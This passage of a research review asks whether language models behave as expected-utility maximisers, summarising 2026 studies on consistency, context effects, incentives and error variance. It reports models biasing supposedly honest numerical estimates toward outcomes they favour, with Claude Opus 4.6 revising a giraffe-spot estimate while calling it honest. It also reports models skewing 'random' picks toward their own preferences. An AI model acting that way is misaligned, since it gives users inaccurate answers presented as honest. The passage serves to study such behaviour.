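They then looked closely at Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, by offering it choices between a sure amount of money and a gamble. A 10% chance of $100 is worth $10 on average, so someone who maximises average winnings prefers it to a sure $5. With reasoning switched on, the model nearly always took the option with the higher average payoff, although nobody had told it to maximise money. It treated stated probabilities almost at face value and showed little sign of weighing losses more heavily than gains.

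An expected-utility maximiser whose utility is proportional to money would choose this way. So would a system that had learned the rule "calculate the average payoff and pick the larger", which textbook problems about gambles could easily reinforce. But when the prompt told the model to feel mild fear, it never gambled, whatever the average payoff, so the calculation controlled the choice only under some instructions. Tak and colleagues give an example in which the model reasons that the gamble is better, then rejects it because the user wants a fearful answer.

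The model also strongly preferred a known 50% chance of winning to an unknown chance. As in Ellsberg's puzzle, this would violate Savage's axioms only if the model still preferred the known chance when the winning and losing outcomes were swapped.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments without reasoning first. Each model had to answer with a single token, the unit of text a model outputs at each step. One investment might have an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. Every model was risk-averse, to varying degrees. The models' rankings of the investments were almost perfectly transitive and responded smoothly to changes in risk and return.

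However, changing an investment's place on the menu could change the value a model attached to it. Adding a plainly worse third investment could change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two. These effects mattered mainly when the model was close to indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders before fitting utilities, which removes the effect of position from their results, so the same model can look consistent in their study and inconsistent in the other.

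### When the amounts disagree

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for amounts of money instead of choices. Each prompt described a person's preferences and then asked one of two questions about flights, apartments or hotels:

- What is the most this person would pay for the item?
- By how much would the price of the second offer have to change for this person to be indifferent between the two offers?

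Suppose a model's answers to the first question are $400 for a morning flight and $300 for an evening one. If the flights cost $350 and $280, the person gains $50 from the morning flight and $20 from the evening one. The evening flight would therefore have to become $30 cheaper to be equally good. If the model's answer to the second question is $80, no single set of dollar values fits both answers.

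Ford and colleagues averaged repeated answers to each question, so random variation could not explain a persistent disagreement. They found large disagreements in all three domains, particularly between the two kinds of question. Their test assumes that a person's gain from an offer is the item's dollar value minus its price. It also concerns a model's judgement of somebody else's preferences, so it doesn't directly test the model's own.

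This result is compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' result because an agent can rank options consistently while giving conflicting dollar amounts for them. Suppose the dollar differences between flights given by the second question were always half those implied by the first. Both sets of answers would give the same transitive ranking of the flights, yet no single set of dollar values would fit both. Tak and colleagues' result is compatible with both findings, since a model can apply the right calculation to a gamble with stated prizes and probabilities and still have no stable dollar value for a morning flight.

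### The same outcomes in another context

Engineers rarely use a language model just to ask which world it prefers. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's utilities stay the same when its task changes. They asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to compare 50 outcomes with no task and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, then fitted separate utilities for each context.

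The broad order of outcomes held across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between them. Saving lives stayed above receiving money, and receiving money above going into debt. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For example, when writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. In a related experiment on rankings of countries, changing one model's context had a much larger effect than rewording the question.

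These changes are evidence against the model having a fixed utility for each listed outcome. They don't rule out a maximiser with some other goal, such as writing what its reader would expect, because its best answer would then depend on whether the reader was a Reddit user or a teacher. Trhlik and colleagues did not separate changes in the model's preferences from changes in what it infers about its user.

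Other studies from 2026 also found that context matters:

- *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compared 30 models' choices between short-term and long-term options in eight scenarios. Some models shifted by more than 20 percentage points, while others barely moved.
- *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt suggested pleasure as when it suggested practical use.
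- *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) inferred each model's preferences once from direct questions and once from its play in strategic games. The direct questions implied much more concern for the environment and for the other player's payoff than the games did.

In the comparison with games, the preferences that explained one set of choices did not explain the other. This comparison is the most direct of the three because it tests whether the same preferences explain both sets.

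*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* reports a direction in the internal activity of two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, that tracks which tasks they prefer as prompts and situations change. A model could therefore use the same internal mechanism to evaluate options in many contexts but assign them values that depend on the context.

### Recovering a goal from decisions

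Another approach is to measure a model's beliefs separately, then work out what goal would explain its decisions. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this for medical diagnosis. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate prompt, they asked the models to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision.

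Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a missed illness costs 4 and deferring costs 0.5. If the probability of illness is p, the expected costs are

diagnose: 1 − p

rule out: 4p

defer: 0.5.

A maximiser with these losses rules out the illness when p is below 0.125, diagnoses it when p is above 0.5 and defers in between. Researchers who know the model's probabilities can infer the relative losses from these switching points.

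The models' decisions were substantially but not fully consistent with the costs that best explained them. All the models did poorly at describing those costs when asked, and at adopting different costs when a prompt specified them. A model's account of its goal was therefore a poor guide to the goal that best fitted its decisions.

### Offering a model what it prefers

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether preferences from pairwise choices motivate a model to work better. They used seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. For each model, they fitted utilities in four domains: saving the lives of people of various religions, saving the lives of people of various nationalities, saving the lives of animals of various species, and political policies. The fitted utilities predicted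 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model in every domain.

The models then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and translated texts from Chinese to English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, the model wrote two entries, one to win funding for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two entries in both orders and judged which was better, without seeing the outcomes at stake.

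Zhou and Ackerman ran 8,400 of these comparisons. They also varied other parts of the prompt to check that the models could change the quality of their writing and that the judges could detect the change. The percentages exclude ties.

| Entry whose wins were counted | Compared with | Wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome at stake | Dispreferred outcome at stake | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
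| Added instruction to make a maximum effort | Same prompt without it | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Prompt calls the model "world-class" | Prompt calls it "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome at stake | Competition with no outcome at stake | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The effort instruction reliably improved quality for 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the preferred outcome did so for none. The effort instruction also made incident reports 66 words longer on average. A preferred outcome made them only 1.6 words longer, a difference that could be due to chance.

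Several further checks gave the same result. Larger gaps in utility did not produce more wins, and letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference. Preferred outcomes also failed to beat the ordinary prompt. The effort instruction had easily beaten that prompt, so the models had room to improve on it.

The interval is consistent with a small effect. The percentages exclude ties, which made up more than half of the comparisons, so any effect on all entries would be smaller.

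### Is the promise credible, and is writing the right test?

A maximiser might ignore the promised outcome because it doesn't believe in the sponsor. Suppose extra effort raises its chance of winning by d, it believes with probability b that the sponsor will pay, and the outcome is worth u more to it than nothing. The expected gain from effort is

b × d × u.

With d = 0.3 and u = 2, the gain is 0.54 if b is 0.9 but only 0.006 if b is 0.01. Zhou and Ackerman did not measure b, so the fitted utilities could be a model's genuine goals even if it writes equally well for every outcome.

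The models wrote worse when the sponsor promised to fund harmful causes, which is some evidence against this explanation because it suggests they were at least sensitive to what the sponsor would fund. But Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid helping. A learned reluctance around harmful text would lower quality whether or not the model believed the promise, so a rule explains the result more easily than an expected-utility calculation does.

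Writing quality may also be too indirect a measure. The effort instruction shows that the models can write better on request and that the judges can detect the improvement. But a model cannot predict how much a better essay would raise its chance of winning, and the judges favoured longer entries, so their verdicts may partly reflect length. Zhou and Ackerman also tried tasks with correct answers, including mathematics and programming, and again found no reliable improvement when the models were working towards outcomes they preferred.

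*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that models' preferences predicted the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found stronger effects in newer models. In one task, a user asks for an accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes and mentions a bet. The user will donate to a good cause if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. Most models gave different estimates when the researchers reversed which side led to the good donation. In one run, the good cause would receive the donation if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million, revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million, and repeatedly described its estimates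 as honest.

In this task the estimate decides where the money goes, so an expected-utility maximiser with moral goals has a much clearer reason to bias its answer than in a writing competition. A model following a rule of favouring whichever answer the prompt links with something good would also show this bias. Betley and colleagues infer the models' moral values from the bias, so the experiment doesn't test whether utilities inferred from one task predict behaviour in another.

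In another experiment, Betley and colleagues asked models which leisure activities they preferred, then asked them in a separate conversation to pick at random between two activities for a user. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models picked the activities they preferred more often. In an exploratory experiment, models also worked harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This suggests that models' preferences can affect some kinds of effort even if they don't affect writing, though many of the biases found were small.

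The two studies also tested different models. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the latest frontier models because of the cost, whereas Betley and colleagues included Claude Fable 5. Since the tasks differed too, comparing the studies can't show whether newer models act on their preferences more than older ones do.

### Random errors

Even a model with a stable goal may pursue it unreliably. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is systematic and how much varies from one attempt to the next:

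error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between the average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their own average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. Suppose the correct answer is 10 and three systems each answer four times:

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8, 8 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 7, 11, 7, 11 | 1 | 4 | 80% |
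| 8, 12, 8, 12 | 0 | 4 | 100% |

Hägele and colleagues used versions of this measure suited to multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent but about as accurate.

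Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger ones were less incoherent on easy questions but tended to be more incoherent on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser moving step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to follow it reliably. Averaging several attempts reduced variance, but a system acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again.

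Hägele and colleagues predict from these results that failures of advanced AI will more often resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. They did the research in summer 2025 on models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, so their measurements may not describe models from late 2026.

A high error-incoherence score also doesn't show that a model violates the axioms of expected utility. A maximiser's choices can vary because it is indifferent between two routes and picks at random, or because it estimates a difficult probability slightly differently on each attempt. In contrast, the professor with cyclic preferences over contracts could choose the same way every time, with no variance, and still violate transitivity. Mazeika and colleagues even build random variation into the utilities they fit.

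*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026) argues that the paper's technical definition of incoherence differs misleadingly from the word's ordinary meaning. The post points out that, under this definition, a system with tiny errors is highly incoherent if most of that error is variance, while a rock is perfectly coherent. Against the paper's prediction, it objects that developers are working hard to build systems that reliably complete long tasks. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that this work reduces total error without specifically targeting variance's share of it.

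*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't establish the conclusion about reasoning length. Comparing attempts at the same question controls for question difficulty, but an attempt may still run long because the model has already become confused. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure used, variance's share of total error, combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. Total error and its causes therefore matter as much as variance's share for predicting what a system will do.

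### What would count for each model of choice

Researchers would have evidence for a maximiser if utilities fitted in one task predicted the model's actions in another without refitting. They would also need to measure the model's beliefs, as in the diagnosis study, so that they don't mistake disbelief in a promise for indifference to the outcome. New information should then change the model's actions by the amount its utilities imply. In the writing competition, for instance, researchers could tell the model that the sponsor will pick the winner by lottery. Effort would no longer affect the outcome, so any extra effort for a preferred outcome should disappear.

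Responses that depend on familiar cues and stay the same when the stakes change would be evidence of rule-following. For example, calling a model "world-class" might improve its essay even when the prompt promises that winning will fund something the model ranks last. A maximiser that believed the promise and cared about what was funded would have a reason to write badly. The improved essay could still serve some other goal, such as following the user's instructions, so researchers would also need to predict the improvement from the model's training, as Brown and Young did for agents in mazes.

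Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrow task, offers a way to test whether a model's choices come from a general utility function or a narrower rule. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open-weight model towards chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices between investments closely matched the targets. Researchers could give such a model decisions about insurance, travel or medical treatment that never appeared in the fine-tuning. If the new attitude to risk came from a general utility function, it should affect those decisions too, whereas a rule learned only for investment menus should leave them unchanged.
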